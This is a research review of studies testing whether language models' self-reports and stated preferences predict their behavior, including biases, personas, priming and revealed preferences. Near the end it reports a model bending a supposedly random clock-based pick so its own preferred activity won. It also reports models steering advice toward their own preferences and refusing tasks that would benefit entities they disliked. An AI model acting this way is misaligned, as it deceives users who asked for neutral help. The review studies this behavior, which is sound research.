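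They also argue that memorization can be useful, since a student who remembers a general principle can apply it to new problems. That is reasonable if the aim is to simulate people, but less reassuring if the aim is to forecast an agent's behavior, because the principle the model has learned may describe what people do rather than what the model itself will do.

Yee and Sharma gave their assets invented names, such as "Asset X427", and generated the price histories. Because a model might still recognize the type of problem, they added scenarios in which a stereotyped answer would be wrong. In one, the model owns an asset that has lost 15% and another that has gained 15%, and selling the loser saves 45 cents a share in tax. To pass, the model had to sell the loser and mention the tax. The models passed 65% to 88% of the disposition-effect scenarios. But these models nearly always sell losers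 anyway, so the sale is weak evidence that they reasoned about the tax.

The reversed endowment gap is harder to attribute to recognition. The models in *Sparks of Rationality* offered more for a mug as buyers than they asked as sellers. A model repeating the famous result for mugs, the best-known object in this literature, would have asked more as a seller, and one giving the textbook rational answer would have named roughly equal prices.

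Yechiam and Tarabeih tested directly whether models copy the loss aversion they read about. They showed GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion, then asked whether the model would accept various coin-flip bets. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported more of it in people, even though the text described it as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to asking them to copy it.

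Another of their experiments did not include that instruction. The models read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and learned that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since 12 is more than 11, this preference isn't evidence that people like either currency more. The models still favored Tenits when they chose for themselves. An agent that reads in its files how earlier users behaved might copy them in the same way, without recognizing any experiment.

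### Simulating a biased person

A model can also show a bias because it is playing someone who has it. Horton and colleagues say they want to learn about people by using models as stand-ins. Their coefficients measure how strongly a model favors the current budget when it speaks as, for example, a car owner who cares about road safety. The same model might favor that budget more or less when it isn't playing anyone.

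In another of their experiments, they asked models what guaranteed sum would be worth as much to them as a gamble. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly named the gamble's average payout. When the prompt said "you are very bad at math", the same models overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as people tend to. The models could evidently give either the biased or the unbiased answer, depending on the persona.

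*Sparks of Rationality* includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, instructed to pretend to be a frightened human, had to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three lives or five. In its written reasoning, it calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average and called it better. It then chose the first, citing the user's instruction to act afraid.

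The low bias scores that Yee and Sharma report also come from a persona. The baseline model was told to act as an analytical investor who goes by expected values, so its low loss aversion is unsurprising. Under a loss-averse persona, GPT-4o-mini's loss-aversion coefficient rose from 1.12 to 3.00, well past the human benchmark. The disposition ratio changed much less. No persona raised it above 0.21, which still means selling losers about five times as readily as winners. The rational-investor persona therefore can't fully explain the preference for selling losers.

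Personas can also make one questionnaire seem to predict another. Yee and Sharma found a correlation of 0.42 between loss aversion in the coin flips and in the portfolio choices. But they pooled the answers of all the personas, and an instruction to find losses painful could raise both measures. To show that either measure predicts the other, they would need to see the correlation among respondents with the same persona.

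Malberg and colleagues cast the model as a manager throughout, so their results don't show whether a bias belongs to the model or to the role it is playing. The neutral price questions in *Sparks of Rationality* assign no role, so the reversed gap is the best candidate here for a tendency of the models themselves.

Testing a model without a role may not be the right way to forecast its behavior as an agent, though. Companies usually give the agents they deploy a role, such as managing a cautious client's savings, and that role may change the model's bias as much as the personas did. A researcher who wants to forecast such an agent should present the vignette after the agent's actual instructions, then repeat it without them to see how much of the bias comes from the role.

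## Self-reports set against behavior in separate tasks

Unlike a vignette, a self-report asks a model to describe itself, for example by rating how cautious it is from 1 to 5. Psychologists use self-reports to predict what people will do, and several research groups have tested whether a model's description of itself matches its behavior in a separate task. None of them tested status quo bias or the endowment effect, and in most of their tasks the model's choices had no consequences. But they compared questionnaire answers with a different kind of response from the same models, which the vignette studies rarely did.

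### Coherent profiles that predict little

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models two questionnaires written for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other measures self-regulation, or how well someone controls their behavior to reach a goal. The researchers compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions gave steadier answers, and their traits correlated much as people's do. For instance, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

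The study then tested 12 trained models on tasks from psychology. The first task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing view, and the score was how often it switched its answer. The task for risk taking was a card game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards add to its score and bad ones carry a penalty.

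Studies of people suggested which way each trait should relate to each task. For example, more self-regulation should go with less risk taking. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links in the expected direction.

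A link can help predict behavior even if it is the opposite of what was expected. For example, developers could use agreeableness scores if models that report high agreeableness reliably gave in to users less often. The 24% is also well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the answers were probably not pure noise. But the links varied so much between models and tasks that nobody could have known in advance which ones to trust.

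Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. Reported agreeableness clearly distinguished the instructed runs from the ordinary ones (a coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy barely did (0.03). A developer who judged the instruction by the questionnaire would have thought it had worked.

The tasks themselves could be at fault, since a card game may be a poor measure of self-regulation even in people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, therefore kept only the 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.54. For each model, they squared the difference between self-report and decision on a five-point scale and averaged the result over traits. People scored 0.445, a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point. In the Qwen3 family, the score rose with model size, from 0.234 for the 8B model to 1.541 (a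 typical difference of about one and a quarter points) for the 235B model.

The human figure makes people look somewhat more consistent than they are, because the researchers had dropped the tasks in which people looked inconsistent. A small gap also isn't always evidence of consistency. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.189, better than people, but only because its self-reports and its decisions both sat near the middle of the scale. Because the gap measures only how far self-reports are from decisions, a questionnaire could leave large gaps and still rank the models correctly.

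### Asking about one specific behavior

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. So the results of Han and colleagues might reflect a limit of the Big Five more than a property of models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested this by comparing the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior.

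According to that theory, the best predictor of an action is the person's intention to take it in that particular setting. The intention depends on whether the person thinks the action is good (attitude), whether they feel others expect it (subjective norm), and whether they feel able to do it (perceived behavioral control). Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behavior in humans as a benchmark. Where a Big Five question might ask whether the respondent is a cautious person, the matching question in the newer questionnaire asks whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game.

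The study tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, the sycophancy test, an honesty task and an implicit bias task. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions, stated how confident it was, and then did so again when reviewing its answers. In the implicit bias task, the model paired words with social groups, which can reveal stereotyped associations.

For each task, the questions described one of two policies, such as playing the card game to avoid losses or to seek gains. The model rated its agreement with statements about following that policy, and the researchers scored how closely its behavior matched the policy. They repeated this with 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), which gave about 54 pairs of scores per model and task across the two policies. They correlated the two scores within each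 model, then averaged the correlations across models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the three tasks that involve voluntary choices, which is within the range found in people. The best Big Five traits reached 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant, and two of those were contrary to expectation. Asking about the specific behavior evidently improves prediction a great deal, at least in this favorable setting.

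The correlation varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Across all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behavior tended to contradict its answers.

### Separate conversations

A company that uses a questionnaire to predict an agent's behavior will normally give the agent the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two in separate conversations. The last two columns below show how well the self-reports from the two versions of the experiment matched each other, and how well the behavior did.

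| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across the four tasks combined. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. People usually act without a completed questionnaire in front of them, so using separate conversations also makes the comparison with the human benchmark fairer.

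Even the honesty result depends on a few models. The average correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations was 0.53, but hardly any model was close to that. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude 4.5 Haiku had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below.

Of the four tasks, the card game relates most closely to loss aversion, the usual explanation of the endowment effect. Its overall correlation with self-reports was weak even within the same conversation, at 0.22. Four models showed a significant positive correlation there, the highest being 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, while the other seven ranged from −0.21 to 0.17. In separate conversations the overall correlation fell to 0.12, but the drop was not statistically significant.

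One check gives the card game link some support, though. Because a model that agrees with almost any statement can distort these correlations, the researchers also subtracted each model's scores under one policy from its scores under the other, which cancels that tendency. In the same conversation, the card game correlation rose to 0.46 after this correction, while the sycophancy correlation vanished. Still, a model that turns over few cards may be averse to risk in general rather than to losses in particular, and the card game is a very indirect test of whether a questionnaire predicts reluctance to sell.

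### Common cause and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues describe two ways a model's answers can match its behavior. Training can shape both, and this common cause makes them match even when the earlier answers are not in the model's context. The match can also come from priming, where the questions and answers are still in the context when the model acts and change what it does. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the priming but leaves any common cause in place.

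The sycophancy result looks like priming. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave in to the user 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. Testing them only after the independence questions would have greatly understated their sycophancy.

Priming affected the card game as well. The models turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains, compared with 8.9 with no questionnaire. Even the Big Five questions, which have nothing to do with the game, raised the average to 13.2. They also cut the rate of giving in to users from 55% to 17%. So a questionnaire can change later behavior even when its questions are unrelated to the task.

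The results of the implicit bias task fit a common cause better. Models expressed strong support for unbiased sorting, yet paired words in much the same stereotyped way whether or not they had answered a questionnaire first. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shaped both the stated intentions and the associations, but in opposite directions. The link is negative and stable, so self-reports could still help predict behavior once someone had established the link's direction.

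We don't know which of these tasks status quo bias resembles. In the study by Weerasekara and colleagues, a single neutral message before the question reordered models' average bias scores, which suggests that context matters a good deal. Before writing a questionnaire, researchers could easily check how much context affects the agent's bias by running the agent task several times with different messages beforehand. If the bias changes with each new context, a score from a separate conversation would probably not predict it well.

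In a long episode, an agent can also prime itself. If it writes in its notes that it is managing a cautious portfolio, it may trade more cautiously for the next hundred steps. Yang and colleagues used a similar method. Before deciding, models wrote down their own traits, stated which ones the situation involved, and planned how to act consistently with them. The gap between self-report and decision shrank in 12 of 13 models. This exercise may be a good way to make an agent follow its self-description, but it doesn't make the questionnaire better at predicting how an agent behaves without the exercise.

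Giving a model a persona does not reliably make its self-reports predict its behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues tested prompts with 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior still lacked one. The honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. These results and the agreeableness experiment suggest caution about the personas in the previous section. A loss-averse persona more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's loss-aversion coefficient in hypothetical coin flips, but its trades might change much less, or not at all.

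### Better questions and more realistic behavior

Questionnaires written for people may measure the wrong things in language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that vary among models, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

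To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. Three AI models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and AI ratings of the tested models correlated at 0.51 on average, so both reflected real differences. The tested models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

Self-reports agreed best with people's ratings on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, although models that reported being wordy did not write noticeably more words (0.12). For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, even though people's ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for the other four traits. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

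For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a laboratory that checked its questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked. Studies of trading agents can avoid this problem because researchers can count sales instead of relying on judges.

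Contreras also included short scenarios with four possible responses, which are much closer to vignettes. The scenarios and the self-ratings covered the same habits, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. So although self-ratings predicted behavior poorly, vignettes would not necessarily do equally badly. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's bias therefore has to test the exact type of question they plan to use.

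Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that questionnaires produce orderly profiles, despite predicting little about behavior, because the wording reveals what each question measures. They gave eight open models standard questionnaires about personality and values. They then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of several prepared replies to real user queries. Earlier ratings by people had linked the replies to particular traits and values.

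Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the model's replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the low correlation was not simply due to the replies being a poor measure of values.

Song and colleagues then asked the models what each item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. The researchers also rewrote the questions to hide their purpose. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewording, traits explained 24% of the variation in answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. For the values questionnaire,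 the share explained fell from 53% to 43%.

The probabilities a model assigns to prepared replies are not the same as its free behavior, let alone its actions as an agent. But the finding about wording applies directly to bias questionnaires. A question that labels one option "the status quo" gives the model a cue about what the researcher is studying, which a brokerage account does not. A vignette that shows the current holding only as a row in a table would probably predict an agent's behavior better, even if it produced a less tidy score.

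### General principles, particular scenarios and neutral answers

Other researchers have used only text but compared what models say in general with what they choose in particular cases. Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and followed each with concrete scenarios. They measured how much the share of answers favoring a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the six questions about risk, it was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini. On one of these six, GPT-4.1 always favored one principle when asked in general and always favored the other in the scenarios.

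Some of these changes are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but accepting the first trade does not imply accepting the second. Some of the general questions also ask what "people" prefer, so the answer may describe humans rather than the model's own preference.

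The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even when told to choose. It did choose in the concrete scenarios. A study that forces a choice, or excludes models that give neutral answers, can therefore get a different result from one that accepts neutral answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the answer options given to models affect the match between their stated values and their choices. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two rankings. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely from model to model. When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the pairwise comparisons, it rose markedly, for example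 from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, it dropped to around zero or below for many models.

The researchers discard neutral answers before they rank the values, which explains both changes. In the general comparisons, this removes near-ties and leaves the strong preferences, which are more likely to hold in a concrete dilemma. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, which left very few choices from which to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero in that condition mostly reflects missing data and doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

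Neutral answers raise a problem for tests of status quo bias that these experiments did not have. A label such as "your current plan" probably matters most when a model has no strong preference between the options, so researchers who remove neutral answers may remove much of the bias along with the noise. An agent that does nothing also keeps what it has, so a model that would answer "depends" in a questionnaire might look strongly biased when managing a brokerage account.

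Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, and consistently did so for the Claude models. Text in the context can change behavior, as the card game showed, but not always in the direction the text describes.

### Within one model or across models

The correlations in these studies measure different things. Song et al. and Mahajan et al. each ranked several values within one model and compared two such rankings. Kocielnik et al. varied one model's prompts and sampling settings and checked whether its answers and behavior changed together, which comes closest to testing the response to change. Contreras compared models with one another, which tests ranking.

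Self-reports can correlate strongly with behavior within each model and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose model A rates its own caution at 4 in one setting and 5 in another, and turns over 12 and then 10 cards in a task where turning over more cards is riskier. Model B rates its caution at 2 and then 3, and turns over 8 and then 6. Within each model, a higher rating goes with fewer cards. But anyone who picked A because it reported more caution would get the model that takes more risk.

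In the card game, changes in a model's reported neuroticism did not predict changes in its play. But across the 11 models, those that reported more neuroticism on average took less risk, with a standardized slope of 0.63. This is encouraging, but it was one of eight such comparisons, and the only other significant result was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports can help people select models, but their evidence for this is thin. With the more specific questions and separate conversations, all four slopes across models were between −0.07 and zero. Their scoring may have hidden real differences, though, because it averages how well a model matches the gain-seeking policy and the loss-averse policy. A model that seeks risk matches the first well and the second badly, so its average can equal that of a cautious model.

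### Noise and small samples

Noisy scores shrink a correlation by an amount that depends on the reliability of both measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behavior measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.25, or 0.3. Contreras ran the formula backward to estimate the true correlations, which raised the figure for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but only moved the one for guardedness from −0.14 to −0.18. Noise may therefore be hiding a useful link for verbosity, but it can't explain why self-reports of guardedness failed to predict behavior.

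The same reasoning applies to the card game, where self-reports had a consistency of 0.23 and behavior 0.41. If we treat those figures as reliabilities, even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of only about 0.31, and the observed correlation of 0.12 would correspond to a true value near 0.4. This estimate is rough because moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation also changed the conditions, so not all of the inconsistency is random. Still, a correlation of 0.12 is weak evidence against a link.

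The number of models also limits what these correlations can show. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, so it is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. With 50 models, the interval would still run from 0.14 to 0.61. Running the same models more times doesn't solve this. For the card game in one conversation, Kocielnik and colleagues report an interval of 0.14 to 0.30 around the average of 0.22, which is narrow because they pooled hundreds of runs. That interval is for the average of these 11 models. Several of the 11 fall far outside it, and a twelfth could too.

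Noisy measurements also increase the number of models a study needs. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. By the same kind of calculation, about 20 models would be enough for a true correlation of 0.6 with perfect measures. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would shrink to 0.3, and the study would need about 85 models. Finding 85 models with unrelated training would be hard, since many come from the same few developers. Repeating each measurement is easier. If repetition raised both reliabilities to 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.54, and about 25 models would be enough.

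## Stated preferences set against choices that models must carry out

A model that says it would sell its inherited shares does not have to sell them. Economists often prefer to infer what people want from choices that have consequences for them, and several research groups have tried to do the same with language models. The groups disagree about which choices qualify, and their results seem to conflict, since stated preferences predicted some behavior almost perfectly and other behavior not at all. None of these studies measured status quo bias or the endowment effect, but they show which kinds of behavior stated preferences can predict.

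### When a choice counts as revealed

Gu and colleagues applied the term "revealed preference" to models' answers about scenarios. In one, the model controls a trolley heading toward five people and can divert it toward one. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for choices with consequences. They object that the trolley scenario is as hypothetical as a general principle, because the model had no reason to think it was really facing that choice.

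In their own experiments, each prompt described two tasks. The model chose one by writing A or B on the first line of its reply, then started on it. The researchers ran three versions with 20 models. One offered a short version of a task and a version twice as long. Another offered two questions to answer, most of them from Quora. The third offered two professional assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations.

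A model that picks the shorter list of temperature conversions may dislike tedium, or it may prefer short outputs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues also offered creative tasks, such as writing crossword clues, and compared the choices at equal output length. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap tended to be larger for more capable models. The gap's correlation with a capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

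The questions were scored on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310 points below otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose one of them over one of the others about 14% of the time. The highest-scoring set was 20 questions built to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write anything. However, a model wrote those 20 questions, while people wrote the other 180, so some of the preference may be for how the questions were written.

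Models that write similar text can behave differently once they have tools. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, and an AI annotator labeled 84% of them "contemplative". With a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If models also give similar answers to a bias questionnaire, it will be hard to rank them by their scores, even if they behave quite differently as agents.

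Wang and colleagues never asked the models to make the same choices hypothetically, so we can't tell whether having to do the task changed any answers. The effect may be small. Each trial starts afresh and the model chooses before doing any work, so the work can affect the choice only if the model expects it, and that expectation comes from the wording of the prompt. In the prompt for the professional assignments, the researchers say they would like to know which task the model would prefer before they assign one, which sounds much like a questionnaire.

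The paper argues that the 300-token limit on the professional assignments did not affect the models' choices, because they didn't know about it. That is reasonable, but the limit also kept the models from completing any long assignment they chose. An agent's later choices may depend on how its earlier work went, which this design can't capture.

The models did not choose carefully even when they had to act on their choices. On the professional assignments, models without reasoning favored either the first or the second position by an average of 417 Elo points, and models with reasoning by 101 points. If two tasks were equally attractive, a model with a 417-point preference would pick its favored position about 92% of the time, and one with a 101-point preference 64% of the time.

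The missing comparison would be easy to add. For status quo bias, it could follow Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate. Some runs would assign the model 40 temperature conversions and offer to swap them for 40 Roman numeral conversions. Others would start with the numerals, and a third group would let the model choose freely between the two. In half the runs in each group, the model would only say what it would do, and in the other half it would have to do the work. The bias is the share of runs in which the model keeps an assigned task minus the share in which it picks that task freely. With about 1,500 runs for each of the four shares, the difference between the stated bias and the bias in action would have a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on some 50,000 choices, so at the same average cost the 6,000 runs would cost roughly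 $100 per model.

### Stated costs and medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared what models say they value with what they decide. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

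A model's decision depends on the probability it assigns to the illness as well as on its values, so Yamin and colleagues asked for that probability separately. Suppose a model, when asked, rates a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of the two errors are equal (9 × 10% = 1 × 90%). If it starts diagnosing only at 30%, its decisions imply that a missed illness is only about 2.3 times as bad (70/30).

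From many such decisions, the researchers estimated the costs that best explained each model's behavior, then asked the model to state its costs. All the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, and the estimated costs matched the decisions substantially better than the stated ones. The models also had trouble adopting a set of costs when the prompt told them to. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so these choices were also hypothetical by the strict standard. A model's stated values can evidently fail to match its decisions even when neither has consequences.

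The same method could help with status quo bias. An agent that keeps its shares in Company A may be reluctant to switch, or it may expect the shares to rise. A researcher could ask the model, in a separate conversation, what return it expects from each company. If it expects more from Company B and trading is free, but the agent still keeps Company A, then a higher expected return can't be the reason. (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits preferences to models' answers, then tests them on choices in games.)

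### Preferred outcomes as rewards

People often work harder to bring about outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do the same. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, so that a larger difference in utility meant a more predictable choice. The utilities correctly predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the estimation.

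The preferences were very consistent, and some were disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an essay about the experiment, models sensibly ranked elephants above cockroaches, but they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. It therefore matters in practice whether such rankings influence a model's work.

Zhou and Ackerman had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for a supposed competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the texts from the two versions without seeing the promise of funding.

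Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). If the promise made no difference, that text would win 50% of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

A null result like this means little without control conditions. Perhaps the judges couldn't tell good texts from bad ones, or the models were already writing as well as they could, or they ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to check these possibilities.

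| First text written with | Second text written with | Share won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well | No added appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |
| A preferred outcome | The prompt without the appeal | 48.6% |

The direct appeal's 76.8% win rate shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges could notice. Still, promising a preferred outcome did not improve on the prompt without the appeal. Harmful outcomes made the essays worse, so the models did not ignore the sponsor. Larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

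The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion. Models presumably dislike them, so a preference may have changed the quality of the work. But a trained reaction to harmful content would explain the result just as well. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and they did not estimate the models' utilities for those causes.

The promises may also have been hard to believe. The model really had to write the essay, but the sponsor who would save 1,000 lives if the essay won was as hypothetical as the trolley. Even a model that believed the promise might write equally well for either outcome, just as a conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another will usually do the same job for both. The experiment shows that a model's ranking of outcomes is a poor guide to how well it writes, but the model might still follow that ranking closely if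 it had to choose between the outcomes.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behavior in the same five models, which they do not name. They had each model choose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and rank 36 of them directly. The rankings derived from the paired choices correlated with the direct rankings at 0.91 to 0.92. They measured behavior in separate conversations, which rules out the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues found when a questionnaire and a task were in the same conversation.

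When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

These are among the highest correlations between a stated preference and separately measured behavior in this literature, but the two questions were very similar: which entity the model preferred, and which one a user should support. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own taste. Still, the behavior matters in practice, because users who ask for advice may get the model's preferences. In a revised version of the study, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users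 priorities that matched or clashed with the model's preferences, and the advice again followed the model's preferences.

Stated preferences were more weakly linked to behavior when the models had to perform a task. The researchers gave the models reading questions from the BoolQ test and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, one tended to answer less accurately for them, and two showed no significant relationship. The effects were tiny. Model C, one of the two that answered more accurately for preferred entities, went from 88.9% correct for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

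Refusals to answer the reading questions were just as mixed. Two models never refused. Model C refused more often when the money would go to an entity it disliked, Model D refused more often when the money would go to one it liked, and the fifth model showed no significant pattern.

Slama and colleagues also gave the models tools and harder tasks: 53 problems from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 16 security exercises from Cybench. They found no detectable difference in success between runs that would benefit a model's five most preferred entities and runs that would benefit its five least preferred, but they warn that the test could have missed small effects. Each group of entities had 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs. If the runs were independent and 80% of them succeeded, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 3 percentage points for GAIA and 5.5 for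 Cybench. The test would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as Model C's on the reading questions.

One proposed explanation is that training models to be helpful suppresses other preferences when a user needs a task done well. Another is that the preferences are shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to guide the model's work. The difference matters for a trading agent, because a preference suppressed by helpfulness could return whenever the user's instructions leave the matter open.

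### Random picks and failed transfers

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested models when the user had explicitly asked them to ignore their preferences. The models first rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In a separate conversation, a group of friends asked the model to settle a disagreement by picking one of two activities completely at random. In some runs the model had no tools, in others it could read a clock accurate to a millionth of a second, and in others it could flip a fair coin. The table shows how strongly each model's ratings correlated with how often it picked each activity. All four models ran at high reasoning settings.

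| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

With the clock, models often read the time first and then chose the rule for turning it into a choice, though they could have decided in advance that an even last digit meant the first option. In one pair of runs, Claude Opus 4.7, which preferred climbing a mountain to an evening at a nightclub, used a different rule each time so that the result was the mountain in both. This is much harder to do with a coin, since heads naturally means the first option.

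The ratings might reflect what the model thinks is good for the user instead of what it likes. To check, Betley and colleagues also asked the models to rate how much each activity benefits the user. These ratings predicted the picks nearly as well as the liking ratings did, and somewhat better for Claude Opus 4.8 without a tool. For most of the models, liking still had some predictive power after the researchers accounted for the user's benefit, but they couldn't rule out that the liking ratings reflected that benefit. A questionnaire about a user's shares would face the same problem.

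How well a model's ratings predict its picks can depend on its reasoning setting. In GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation between ratings and picks fell as the reasoning setting rose. At the highest setting, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor 4.8 showed a bias.

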